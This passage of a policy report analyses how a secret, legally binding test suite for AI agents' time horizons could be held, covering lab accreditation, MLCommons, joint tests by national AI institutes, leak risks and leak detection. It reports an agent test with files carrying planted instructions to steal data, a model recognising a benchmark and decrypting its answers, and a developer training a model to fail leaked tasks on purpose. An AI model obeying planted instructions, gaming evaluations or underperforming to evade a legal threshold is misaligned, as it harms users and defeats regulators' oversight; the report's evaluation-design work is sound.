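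Other drafts have moved away from what a time-horizon law needs. NIST's *Outline* for the broader testing standard puts specific methods in an appendix because they are varied and some are immature. Another NIST draft helps organizations design assessments for their own purposes instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). That approach is sensible for a bank choosing a chatbot, but a binding suite has to be the same for everyone. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, left tests of agents on long tasks out of its best-practice document and referred readers to other sources, including CAISI's draft and an example protocol from METR. No public body seems to have finished a standard for the measurement a time-horizon law would depend on.

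### Checking the laboratories

A written method is of little use if laboratories follow it badly. Other industries deal with this by accrediting laboratories. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, an accreditation body checks that a laboratory has competent staff, uses suitable methods, estimates its margins of error and handles complaints properly. Regulators can then accept the laboratory's results without repeating every test.

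Accredited laboratories also take proficiency tests, and ISO/IEC 17043 sets rules for the organizations that run them. An organizer sends the same sample to many laboratories without telling them the expected answer, then compares their results. A water laboratory might receive a bottle with a known amount of lead. Laboratories that measure time horizons could receive an open-weight model.

Laboratories commonly report the comparison as a z-score, the distance from the reference value divided by the spread the organizer considers acceptable. Because horizons grow by ratios, it makes sense to measure that distance in doublings:

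z = log₂(h / H) / σ

Here h is the laboratory's horizon, H is the reference horizon and σ is the acceptable spread. Suppose H is 120 minutes and σ is 0.3 doublings. A laboratory that gets 150 minutes has a z-score of about 1.1, which is unremarkable. One that gets 75 minutes scores about −2.3. By the usual convention, a score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning and one beyond 3 requires action. The second laboratory would therefore have to look for a cause, such as a poor scaffold.

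The organizer would have difficulty setting a reference value, because nobody can make a model with a known horizon the way a chemist can prepare a sample with a known amount of lead. It would have to use the average of the laboratories' results or the result of one especially thorough team. If every laboratory failed to elicit the model's full ability, their results would agree closely but be too low.

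Kalkar and colleagues recommend hiding some proficiency tests in routine work, so that evaluators don't know when someone is checking them. A regulator could send a laboratory an open-weight model under a false name and see whether the laboratory evaluated it as carefully as a well-known developer's product. Capable evaluators might recognize the model, but they would still have to wonder whether each unfamiliar model was a test.

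Kalkar and colleagues write that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist. The new ISO/IEC 42006 standard covers organizations that certify a company's AI management system, meaning its policies and procedures, so a certifier could meet it without ever testing an agent. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program with different levels and specialties, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. An accreditor would also have to check that the test method is valid, because a laboratory can follow an invalid method without error.

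### MLCommons and its hidden prompts

An industry body can keep a secret. MLCommons, a consortium whose members include many of the largest technology companies, has run a partly hidden safety test called AILuminate since December 2024. It sends a chatbot requests that could lead to harm, in twelve categories such as violent crime, privacy and suicide, and measures how often the answers break the test's rules.

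For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 private prompts for the official test. It scores the answers with a group of specially trained AI models, which it also keeps private. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported that no model in the first round had advance access to the evaluation prompts or any access to the scoring system.

A company that wants a grade can first take an online practice test. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, this test uses about half of the full prompt set and the same private scoring system as the official test, and its result very closely approximates the official one. The company may use the practice result internally but may not publish it under the MLCommons name. When ready, the company takes the official test, which uses the complete secret set.

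People outside MLCommons have seen some of the content, because the consortium bought prompts from several suppliers. One of them, Toloka, says it worked on 12,000 prompts in English and French. But MLCommons ordered more than twice as many prompts as it needed and divided them into practice and official sets, so a supplier that remembered everything it wrote would not necessarily know which prompts were in the official set. A custodian could do the same with short tasks, but buying twice as many ten-week tasks would be very expensive.

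A standards body can have AI developers as members and still keep its test prompts secret from them. MLCommons does this by separating the rules from the prompts. Specialists from Google, Meta and Microsoft helped develop its AILuminate benchmark, and the first round graded models from all three companies. Their employees could debate what counts as a dangerous answer without seeing the official prompts. NIST, a public agency, does something similar with its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which lets developers volunteer their models for tests on data they have not seen, in an environment NIST controls.

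### What long tasks and a legal threshold would change

A small leak would do less damage to AILuminate than to a suite of long tasks. If 100 of AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts reached a developer, the score could change by less than one percentage point. Version 1.1 of METR's suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, the ones that matter most for frontier models, so a leak of three would compromise about a tenth of them. Each long task also comes with files, tools and a scoring program, which take more people to build and reveal more if they leak.

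MLCommons also avoids a custodian's most labor-intensive work. It does not have to time people on its prompts, and its scoring models can judge thousands of short answers with little human help. It has started to look at agents, but its focus is closer to ordinary business. For a 2025 meeting attended by 34 organizations, MLCommons (2025) asked what evaluations a company would need before launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. Its founder, Peter Mattson, told AIwire in *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) that AILuminate deals with near-term, practical product safety. A suite meant to detect an agent that can automate months of AI research would need different specialists.

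The practice test would also have to change. Letting a company practice against the real scoring system makes sense when the goal is a safer chatbot, because tuning the product to refuse dangerous requests is roughly what MLCommons wants. A developer facing a legal threshold might instead use practice runs to find settings that keep its score just below the limit. The custodian could offer a few public tasks so that developers can check their connections, and score private tasks only in the official test.

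AILuminate is also voluntary, whereas the custodian of a legally binding suite would need the power to test a model whose developer does not want to take part. Most of AILuminate's grades compare a system's rate of bad answers with that of a reference built from open models, but a legal threshold has to stay where the legislature set it even when every model improves.

The hardest change would be limiting the members' rights. In most consortia, members pay dues, elect the board and approve the work program. For a binding suite, a separate unit would have to write, choose and retire the tasks, with staff whom the members could not dismiss and a budget fixed for several years. If members voted on that budget every year, they could delay a new suite without seeing any of its tasks, and a year without a usable test could help a developer close to the threshold as much as a leak would.

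## Could a consortium of national AI institutes hold it jointly?

A frontier developer usually sells the same model in dozens of countries. If each country had its own suite, the model could be over the legal threshold in one market and under it in another. National AI institutes could avoid this by building a single suite together. Unlike most standards bodies, their consortium would have no companies as members. Ten governments already belong to a network that could become such a consortium.

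### The International Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It has no treaty, so it cannot require a developer to hand over a model or a member to accept a result. So far it has run three joint testing exercises and produced some guidance on method.

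In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts missing from a supplied text. The British institute later concluded from the early exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second joint exercise, from February 2025. Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages on harms ranging from privacy violations to violent crime. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by up to about 10 to 15%. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different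 computing setups, which was an early case of members rerunning one another's work. The test content was not secret. Some of it came from MLCommons' AILuminate, and the datasets are in a public repository.

### The agent exercise of July 2025

The third exercise is the closest precedent for a joint suite, because it tested agents and divided the work among nine members. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, and Britain led tests of the agents' hacking skill.

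The first part used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks directly asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to steal data or money. A third group made vague requests that a careless agent could mishandle, for instance by sending private details to the wrong one of two people with the same name. All the tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real harm. Two unnamed models acted as agents, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). Two other models and human annotators judged the transcripts.

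Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and Model B passed 23%. Depending on the language, the better AI judge disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36% of cases, and the other judge in 23 to 41%. When the judges disagreed with the humans, they were usually too lenient. For example, an agent might start on a malicious request and then pause to ask a question. Humans marked this as a failure, but the judges sometimes passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

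In the second part, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, E and F, on 119 hacking puzzles from two public collections. They began with the same settings, including ten attempts at each puzzle, and then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on success, and doubling the amount of text a model could process and produce barely helped. The choice of collection mattered far more, with model E solving about 68% of the puzzles in the easier one and about 10% in the harder one.

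### What went wrong

Some of the agents' failures were caused by the testers' mistakes. The instructions for one puzzle named a file encrypt.txt when it was actually called encrypt.py, and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search also found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or a broken connection, in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. These faults may not have caused the failures, since the agents could still have solved the puzzles another way. But if they did cause some, they probably hurt Model F more, making the comparison unfair.

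Translation caused other problems. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool the agent needed, so the tool failed. Model B seemed to protect sensitive information better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team that checked the Farsi runs thought the model was just worse at following the planted instructions. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A suite written only in English would avoid most of these problems, but it would not show what an agent can do for a user who works in Japanese.

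The final report contains inconsistencies too. Its Farsi chapter puts Model A's pass rate in English at 57.1%, while its French chapter puts it at 60%, perhaps because the two teams treated unscorable runs differently. The detailed results show Model E doing worse as testers raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, while Model F was unaffected. The list of key findings swaps the two models, and so does UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

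These mistakes did no harm, because the models were anonymous and the members wanted to improve their methods, not rank models. In a binding suite, swapping two labels could impose one company's legal duty on its competitor. A single institute could make the same mistakes, but a consortium has more chances to make them, since one member may write a task, another translate it and a third run it. One editorial team would need the authority to approve the final version of every task, and a second institute should recalculate every published figure from the original logs. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025, so it is unclear whether the members have solved these problems.

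### Agreement on paper

Since then the Network has focused on guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of consensus that the Network published in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start, make their methods repeatable, check transcripts for errors, report uncertainty, and consider other languages and cultures. They should also fit the test conditions to the purpose, describe each evaluation separately, and make the main findings easy to understand.

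The members left five questions open:

- whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm
- what to do first when money, people and time are short
- which information to share and which to withhold
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it

Whoever drafts a statute with a binding suite would have to settle at least the third and the fifth: what stays secret, and whether the threshold applies to a bare model, the developer's finished product, or the model with the best scaffold the testers can build.

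The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026. By then members had written posts on several of the questions, and the Network had finished its first best-practice guide, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends keeping questions or answers private so that models can't train on them. But it assumes that evaluators will use existing tests, and doesn't cover how to build new ones or interpret the results. Members plan to work on agents next.

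### A consortium with developers inside

In an earlier proposal, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) described a consortium of AI developers and outside evaluators that would advise governments. The consortium would set standards, certify evaluators and direct them toward neglected risks. If a test revealed a dangerous new ability, it would quickly warn other developers and could coordinate a response, such as a joint pause in training.

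Gruetzemacher and colleagues worried about a race to the bottom, in which the most lenient evaluators attract the most business. Countries can compete in the same way, because a country with lax rules gets the investment while much of the risk falls on others.

A consortium made up only of governments would probably hear about a new danger later than one that included developers, who work with their models every day and usually see problems first. But a consortium with developer members would have to keep the tasks in a private suite from them, as MLCommons does with its prompts. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks AI companies to rely only on evaluators they neither own nor govern. By that standard, developers should have no vote in the body that holds the suite. They could still sit on an advisory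 group to share warnings and comment on the scoring rules.

### How chemical weapons laboratories check each other

Governments that distrust each other already rely on one another's laboratories to detect chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty banning them, sends samples from inspections and suspected attacks to national laboratories it has approved. The treaty requires at least two of these laboratories to analyze any sample that leaves the site.

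The laboratories must keep proving their skill in official proficiency tests, which OPCW staff run. In each test, one experienced laboratory usually prepares the samples and another evaluates the results. The others get six samples and have 15 days to identify any suspicious chemicals, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*.

OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) says a laboratory needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 or an equivalent standard to be designated, and must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests. It also needs at least two As and a B in its three most recent tests. It normally has to take a test every year. If it fails one, the OPCW may suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples.

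In March 2026 the scheme had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, and the OPCW had suspended four of them. It publishes each laboratory's grades by name, including those of military laboratories. A Japanese one that earned an A in 2023 received two Cs and a B in its next three tests. Laboratories from the United States, China, Russia and Iran all take part under the same rules.

A consortium of AI institutes could admit members to the testing work in a similar way. Nobody can prepare a model with a known time horizon, but one institute could hide ten cheated runs among a hundred honest ones, or put a fault in a scoring program, and see which members noticed. An institute that missed them could still contribute tasks but would not score binding tests until it passed. The OPCW also pairs weaker laboratories with stronger ones and lets them exchange staff, according to its *Designated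 Laboratories*. This arrangement would suit institutes with little experience of running agents.

Setting up such a scheme takes time. The OPCW began practice exercises on samples such as blood and urine in 2009 and ran five before holding its first official test in 2016. The AI institutes ran three joint exercises in about eight months, but none of these graded the institutes.

### What the members would gain

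The most obvious advantage is that members would share the cost. If ten members split the $4.8 million for timing people on thirty ten-week tasks equally, each would pay $480,000, less than 5% of the American center's yearly allocation. They would have to spend some of the savings on coordination.

Governments could use the same measurement without having identical laws. One could restrict the release of models with horizons above 100 hours and another could choose 200. A company would also have less reason to launch first wherever the test was easiest, which would remove one of the races that Gruetzemacher and colleagues feared. But an error in the suite would affect every market at once.

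Members could guard against such errors by having several institutes test the same model separately, but they would need to agree beforehand how to combine the results. Suppose a model's true horizon is 120 minutes and institutes' results vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. The average of three results has a standard error of 0.3/√3, or about 0.17 doublings, so it would fall between 106 and 135 minutes about two times in three. A cautious regulator might prefer the highest of the three, because poor preparation makes a model look less capable than it is. But the highest of three results is usually too high. In this case it would be too high by about 0.25 doublings on average, which would turn 120 minutes into about 143, and a developer with a model near the threshold could reasonably object.

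### Unequal members with different interests

Members have had very different roles so far. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes in charge of the three exercises also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Neither Kenya nor Canada is documented as having run a model in any exercise. Canada is rich, so money alone can't explain the pattern, and the public records don't show whether either country chose its role.

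Adan and colleagues think every participant should get direct access to the models and lead part of the work, because otherwise a participant can contribute to a test without being able to repeat it. That is a fair demand when a country is going to enforce the result. But it would mean sharing a private suite's tasks with more institutes, some of which have little experience of running agents. Admitting institutes by proficiency test seems a better compromise, provided the richer members pay for the training. Until an institute qualified, it could help set the scoring rules and inspect retired tasks.

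National interests would be harder to manage. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the American center participates to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will keep advocating for US interests. Other members also have domestic companies to consider. France took part in the exercise that tested Mistral Large, a French company's model. The members published those results without identifying which model was which, but a legal test has to name the model.

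The natural rule is that no institute may score a model from its own country. This would exclude France from a few tests and the United States from most of them, because most leading models are American. The United States might accept the rule if its institute could check the logs afterward and challenge the result. Or it might prefer to run its own test.

### If a member leaves

The United States led the first exercise, stayed out of the third, and hosted the San Diego meeting five months later. A voluntary network can work with uneven participation, but a binding suite would need every member to deliver its tasks on time.

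An American departure would do disproportionate damage to the ten-member consortium, because most frontier developers are American and the White House has already asked them once to withhold new models from Britain. The remaining governments could still require a test before a model goes on sale in their countries. A joint threat to block sales would be much stronger than Britain's alone, since few companies would want to give up the EU, Japan and Britain at once.

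A founding agreement could require members to give 12 months' notice before leaving, which is about as long as a suite with tenfold headroom lasts. The remaining members could then build the next suite without the departing institute, and most of the tasks it had seen would soon be obsolete. A government that wants to leave quickly might ignore the notice period, so a second institute should always be able to run and repair each task. Having members pay their contributions a year in advance would also help.

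### Secrets between allies

The Network has not yet had to keep much secret. Its members took most of the tasks for the agent exercise from public collections and ran them on open-source software. Realistic tasks on cyberattacks or biological weapons might draw on intelligence, which the United States shares much more freely with Britain, Canada and Australia than with most other members. Canada's institute has argued for being open about methods but withholding dangerous datasets, an approach that could be hard to apply even among the ten members.

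An inner circle of members could hold the most sensitive tasks and give the other members only the scores. The other members would then be enforcing a law based on tests they could not inspect. Alternatively, each institute could keep its own share of the suite, run it on every model and report which tasks the model passed. Intelligence would stay in the country it came from, and other members could check an institute's scoring on older tasks that were no longer sensitive. But developers would have to deal with several testing teams, and every additional holder increases the chance of a leak.

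### China's absence

A suite held by the present members would leave out China, the country most likely to produce a rival to American frontier models. The members can already test China's open-weight models. For closed models, they could make the test a condition of sale in their own markets, as they do with other foreign products. A developer that sold only in China would escape the test. One that wanted to sell abroad might see it as a trade barrier, particularly when an American agency describes the Network as a way to counter authoritarian influence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also expected distrust to make it hard for Western countries to verify evaluations of developers in the East.

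Full Chinese membership is probably unrealistic for now, since it would mean sharing private cyberattack tasks with a government that several members regard as a leading source of such attacks. The chemical weapons scheme avoids this problem because laboratories receive samples made for the test and don't have to share their countries' secrets. AI institutes could copy this by inviting Chinese institutes to test the same open-weight models on retired tasks and compare results. Each side could then run its own private suite on those models and publish only the horizons. If the horizons were close, each government would have some reason to believe the other's figures for closed models.

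## How does the risk of a leak grow with the number of holders?

If all ten members of an international consortium could run the whole suite, a task could leak from any of the ten institutes. Basic probability gives a rough estimate of the risk each extra copy adds. But whoever holds the suite, a task can also reach a developer through the test itself.

### Authors, testers and stored copies

The first people to know a private task are the ones who write it. METR gives each task in its HCAST collection one of four privacy levels:

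- fully private, meaning that only METR has seen and used the task
- public problem, where the task is online somewhere but the solution isn't
- public solution, where both are online
- easy to memorize, where the solution is online and looks particularly easy for a model to memorize

The top privacy level depends on trust, as an HCAST contributor points out in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. METR marked the contributor's task fully private, although the contributor had recruited someone to test it. If the contributor had reused the idea elsewhere, or posted a solution that someone else then summarized, METR would have had no obvious way to find out.

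Human baselining brings in many more people, and someone who spends ten weeks on a task will remember it well. With thirty such tasks and four attempts at each, the custodian could limit what each tester is able to leak by showing them only one task. It would then need 120 testers instead of about 24, so more people could leak something.

Staff usually know more of the suite than any tester does. Files can also leak by accident, through a stolen laptop, a forgotten backup or a badly protected repository.

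Tasks can also leak through publication. Researchers often release transcripts of agents' runs so that others can check their work, and a transcript usually contains the task and sometimes a working solution. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, reached the public web through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. A model with web access can come across them during the test. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test and decrypted its answers. METR publishes the solutions to some of its tasks in zip files to keep scrapers from collecting them, but this is unlikely to stop an agent that can decrypt answers.

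An agent that searches the web sends pieces of the task to a search engine, and the largest search engine belongs to Google, which develops frontier models. Private tasks should therefore run without internet access unless the work requires it.

### The test run itself

Unlike NIST's face-recognition tests, a test of a closed frontier model normally requires sending the tasks to the developer's servers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the risk as disclosing "the test" to the "tested". Agents increase this risk because they typically send the record of their work back to the model at every step, so a run of several days could deliver the same instructions thousands of times. The custodian can keep the scoring program, but a developer that saved the instructions could write its own and train on the task.

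The usual protection is zero data retention, a promise by the company running the model not to store prompts or responses after processing them. METR requires this of the companies that run open-weight models on its private tasks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that rules against logging and strict contracts have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential at Google. That may well be true, but the testers can't check it.

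Exceptions to the promise could also expose tasks. Developers screen requests for misuse, and tasks about cyberattacks or dangerous biology are the most likely to be flagged and shown to an employee. An agreement for a binding suite would have to cover the screening systems, temporary caches, crash reports and any cloud company that rents machines to the developer.

A technical alternative is to run the model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where the hardware encrypts data in memory. The chip first produces a signed statement identifying the software that is running. The developer checks this statement before releasing the key to the model's weights, and the tester checks it before releasing the key to the prompts. The model runs on the prompts only inside the enclave.

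Google DeepMind has tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model on some of MLCommons' hidden prompts, and Singapore's AI institute then tested it on its own prompts. The method hid the prompts and responses from Google and the weights from the testers. The British institute and Anthropic had tried the method in 2024, but only with public material, including the old GPT-2 model.

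*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes an enclave on one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's own cloud. A large frontier model working for days on one task would need many chips. Using the developer's own cloud is also a weakness, because someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from such systems. Academic researchers showed this in 2025 with cheap equipment, in an attack called TEE.fail. A custodian would be safer using machines in a government data center or at a cloud company that has no frontier model of its own.

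Commercial versions are starting to appear. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) mentions a technical design from Anthropic and a Microsoft service that runs language models this way. A statute could begin by requiring zero-data-retention agreements and set a date by which developers must offer an enclave.

### The arithmetic of extra copies

Suppose that each holder of a full copy has the same yearly chance p of leaking it, and that leaks at different holders are independent. One holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and n holders all do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak in a year is therefore

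1 − (1 − p)^n

Over several years, the exponent is the number of holders times the number of years. If p, the chance that one holder leaks in a given year, is 3%, then one holder has a 14% chance of a leak over five years. Five holders have a 14% chance of at least one leak in one year and a 53% chance over five years. The 3% is only an illustration, because nobody appears to have measured how often custodians leak.

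Now let each of five bodies hold a separate share, so that nobody has the whole suite.

| Arrangement | Some leak in one year | Some leak in five years | What one leak exposes | Whole suite exposed in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body with a full copy | 3% | 14% | Everything | 3% |
| Five bodies with full copies | 14% | 53% | Everything | 14% |
| Five bodies with a fifth each | 14% | 53% | A fifth | About 1 in 41 million |

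Splitting the suite among five bodies leaves the average loss at 3% of the tasks a year, the same as with a single holder. A single holder has a small chance of losing the whole suite, while the five bodies have a larger chance of losing a fifth of it.

A suite lasts only about a year, so the five-year figures cover about five successive suites. A leak of retired tasks does no harm, so the one-year column is the better guide to the risk for any one suite.

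The results depend heavily on p, each holder's yearly chance of a leak. With five full copies, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 2.5% if p is 0.5%, and 41% if p is 10%. Holders can also differ in how careful they are. If four have a 1% chance each and a careless fifth has a 15% chance, the total is 18%, and leaving out the fifth lowers it to 4%. A consortium would therefore gain more from refusing copies to members with poor security than from making small security improvements at the others.

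An arrangement that appears to have a single holder can also involve several copies. If a contractor, the government's repository and an escrow agent each keep one, the chance of a leak is 9% a year.

Developers' servers add to the risk as well. Suppose the custodian tests models from five developers, and each developer has a 3% yearly chance of keeping tasks it should have deleted. The chance of some leak is then 17% with one custodian and 26% with five full copies. Moving from one custodian to five raises the risk by a little over half, compared with almost fivefold when developers are left out of the calculation. Splitting the suite into shares doesn't reduce the risk from developers, because every share has to run on every model. A task that one developer keeps may stay with that developer, while thieves who steal a copy from the custodian could sell it to anyone.

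### When the holders share a weakness

The formula's least realistic assumption is that leaks at different holders are independent. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists insiders, contractors, exposed keys and shared testing environments among the threats to remote evaluations. Several holders can easily share a contractor or a testing environment. If five institutes hired the same company to write their tasks, or stored their shares with the same cloud provider, one break-in could expose all five.

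To see the effect, split each holder's 3% into a 1% chance of a common failure that hits everyone and a 2% chance of a separate failure. The chance of some leak in a year becomes

1 − 0.99 × 0.98^5

or about 10.5%. That is lower than 14%, because some of the leaks now happen together. But the chance of losing all five shares rises from 1 in 41 million to about 1%. A common weakness makes leaks rarer and much more damaging.

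If the institutes shared nothing and each built its own testing software, their results might be hard to compare, as METR's change of platform showed. They should probably use the same software but keep separate storage, encryption keys and task writers. A malicious software update would still be a risk, but they could reduce it by running the software on machines whose only internet connection is the link to the model.

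### How much harm can a fifth do?

A leak of one share can raise an agent's measured time horizon a lot. The agent in the earlier worked example had a horizon of 128 minutes. Suppose a fifth of the tasks at every length get into its training data, and it now always passes those while doing as well as before on the rest. If its success rate on tasks of some length was p before the leak, its measured rate is now 0.2 + 0.8p. The measured rate reaches 50% where p is 37.5%, which on the agent's original curve is at about 231 minutes, so the leak has raised the measured horizon by 80%.

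An accidental leak would hurt the developer, because it would inflate the model's measured horizon and a longer horizon brings heavier duties. A developer that wanted to exploit leaked tasks would train its model to recognize them and fail. If the agent failed every task in the leaked fifth, its measured success rate would fall to 0.8p and its horizon to about 71 minutes. At the current pace, that would delay a duty by about three months. A custodian would therefore have to look for suspiciously bad results as well as the inflated scores that companies usually worry about.

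Shares become useful once somebody notices the leak. The custodian can drop the exposed fifth and recalculate the horizon from the other tasks. The margin of error grows by only about 12%, since it varies roughly inversely with the square root of the number of tasks. If a full copy has leaked, the custodian has no unexposed tasks to use for the recalculation.

### METR's public and private tasks

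Dropping exposed tasks works well only if they resemble the tasks that remain. In version 1.1 of METR's suite, both the task and its solution are public for 1 of 66 very short tasks, 28 of 157 HCAST tasks, and all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of hard machine-learning research problems. These are about 15% of the suite. When METR left them out, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, and some rose. But the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A law with a ten-hour limit would therefore have covered the model if its horizon was measured on the full suite, but not if it was measured on the remaining tasks.

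Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, success rates rose from between 0 and 50% for Claude Opus 4.5 to between 86 and 100% for Opus 4.6. METR thinks these scores are legitimate, although a leak would produce the same pattern. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench material. Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on other tasks that, like these, involve making a program faster or better. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

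METR's explanation is plausible, but a regulator could not have used the scores alone to rule out a leak. The result also shows why each holder's share should have a similar mix of subjects and task lengths. Removing 15% of the tasks took out all of RE-Bench, and with it most of one kind of work. If Britain held all the cyberattack tasks and Japan all the AI research tasks, removing either share after a leak would change what the suite measures. Mixing the shares conflicts with keeping tasks based on a country's intelligence in that country, so those tasks might need a separate test with its own threshold.

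Transformer's *Against the METR graph* puts the exposed share of HCAST much higher, at around 34%, or 64 tasks, and argues that these are almost certainly in frontier models' training data. That count covers all of HCAST, but METR's first suite used only 97 of its tasks. The public listings include a request that developers not train on the examples, though nobody outside the companies can tell whether they comply. METR has since moved to the suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026, so neither percentage describes its current tests.

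A custodian that used only its best-protected tasks might have too few. The HCAST contributor reran METR's forecast using only fully private HCAST tasks, which left 32 of the 170 tasks in the first suite. A METR researcher replied that losing so many tasks made the margins of error about 2.3 times wider. The cut also removed every task that models before GPT-4 could do, which made the trend nearly seven times less certain overall. After the contributor put the very short tasks back, the forecast date for models doing month-long tasks was half a year later than with the full suite, or two years later using only models since GPT-4o. METR had already spent more than $150,000 on timing people, and said it had no time to build 170 good private tasks.

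### Finding out that a task has leaked

The simplest way to detect a leak is a canary, a unique string of random characters in every file of a task. Developers can use it to filter their training data, and a tester can check whether a model can complete the string. Canaries mainly catch copied files, so they will miss a blog post that explains the task in new words or a former tester who describes it to a colleague.

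Testers can also give a model part of a task and see whether it supplies details it could not have guessed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that a public set of software repair problems had leaked into training data, with evidence from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and dropped it in February 2026. A private suite should leak more slowly than a public one, but if a leak went unnoticed for the same 18 months, the suite's useful life would be over before anyone found it.

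Decoys could expose a leak faster. The custodian would write a few false solutions, each with a distinctive wrong answer that no honest attempt would produce, and store them with the real ones. A model that gave one of those answers would almost certainly have had access to the file. If every holder's copy had different decoys, the wrong answer would also show whose copy had leaked. Decoys wouldn't help detect a developer that kept only the instructions from an earlier test, because the solutions never left the custodian.

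For that route, the custodian can compare a model's scores on old and new tasks. A model cannot have trained on a task written after its training ended, so a much higher score on older tasks than on equally difficult new ones is a warning sign. The comparison is weak when there are few tasks. With 30 in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 12 percentage points, so passing 70% of the old tasks and 50% of the new ones would be suspicious but not strong evidence. With 120 in each group, the typical gap would be about 6 points, and the same result would be strong evidence. Few custodians could afford 240 long tasks, but they could pool results from several models by the same developer.

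Access records help when the scores are unclear. If the custodian logs every time someone opens a task, it can at least identify the people who could have leaked it and the developers' servers it could have leaked from.

### After a leak

After a leak, the custodian first has to decide which results it still trusts. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for public rankings of coding agents to include leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. A custodian could do the same and publish the horizon with and without the suspect tasks. If both figures are on the same side of the legal threshold, the leak doesn't change the developer's duties. If they aren't, the custodian needs replacement tasks.

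Replacing leaked tasks takes time. Baselining six new ten-week tasks, a fifth of a set of thirty, would cost about $960,000 at $100 an hour and take ten weeks even if every tester worked at once. The frontier horizon would rise by more than half in that time. It would be wiser to build a spare share of tasks with the rest of the suite, store it elsewhere, and send none of it to a developer until it is needed.

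The custodian's other options depend on its powers. METR could only ask Anthropic whether it had trained on the tasks. A regulator with the right statute could order a developer to search its training data for the canaries, and fine it for a false answer. An evaluation organization under contract would have to ask the regulator to do this. It would also have a reason to hide its own leaks, since admitting one might lose it the next contract. Its contract should therefore require it to report a leak within a day or two, and penalize concealment more heavily than the leak itself.

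A standards body would need standing permission to withdraw tasks without a vote, because its ordinary procedure could take most of the time that a suite is usable. Members of a consortium could keep using the remaining shares while the institute that had the leak rebuilt its own. But they would first have to learn of the leak, and a government might not want to admit that a foreign intelligence service had broken into its systems. If each share contained different decoys, the other members could find out anyway.

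## Who answers in law when the test is wrong or does harm?

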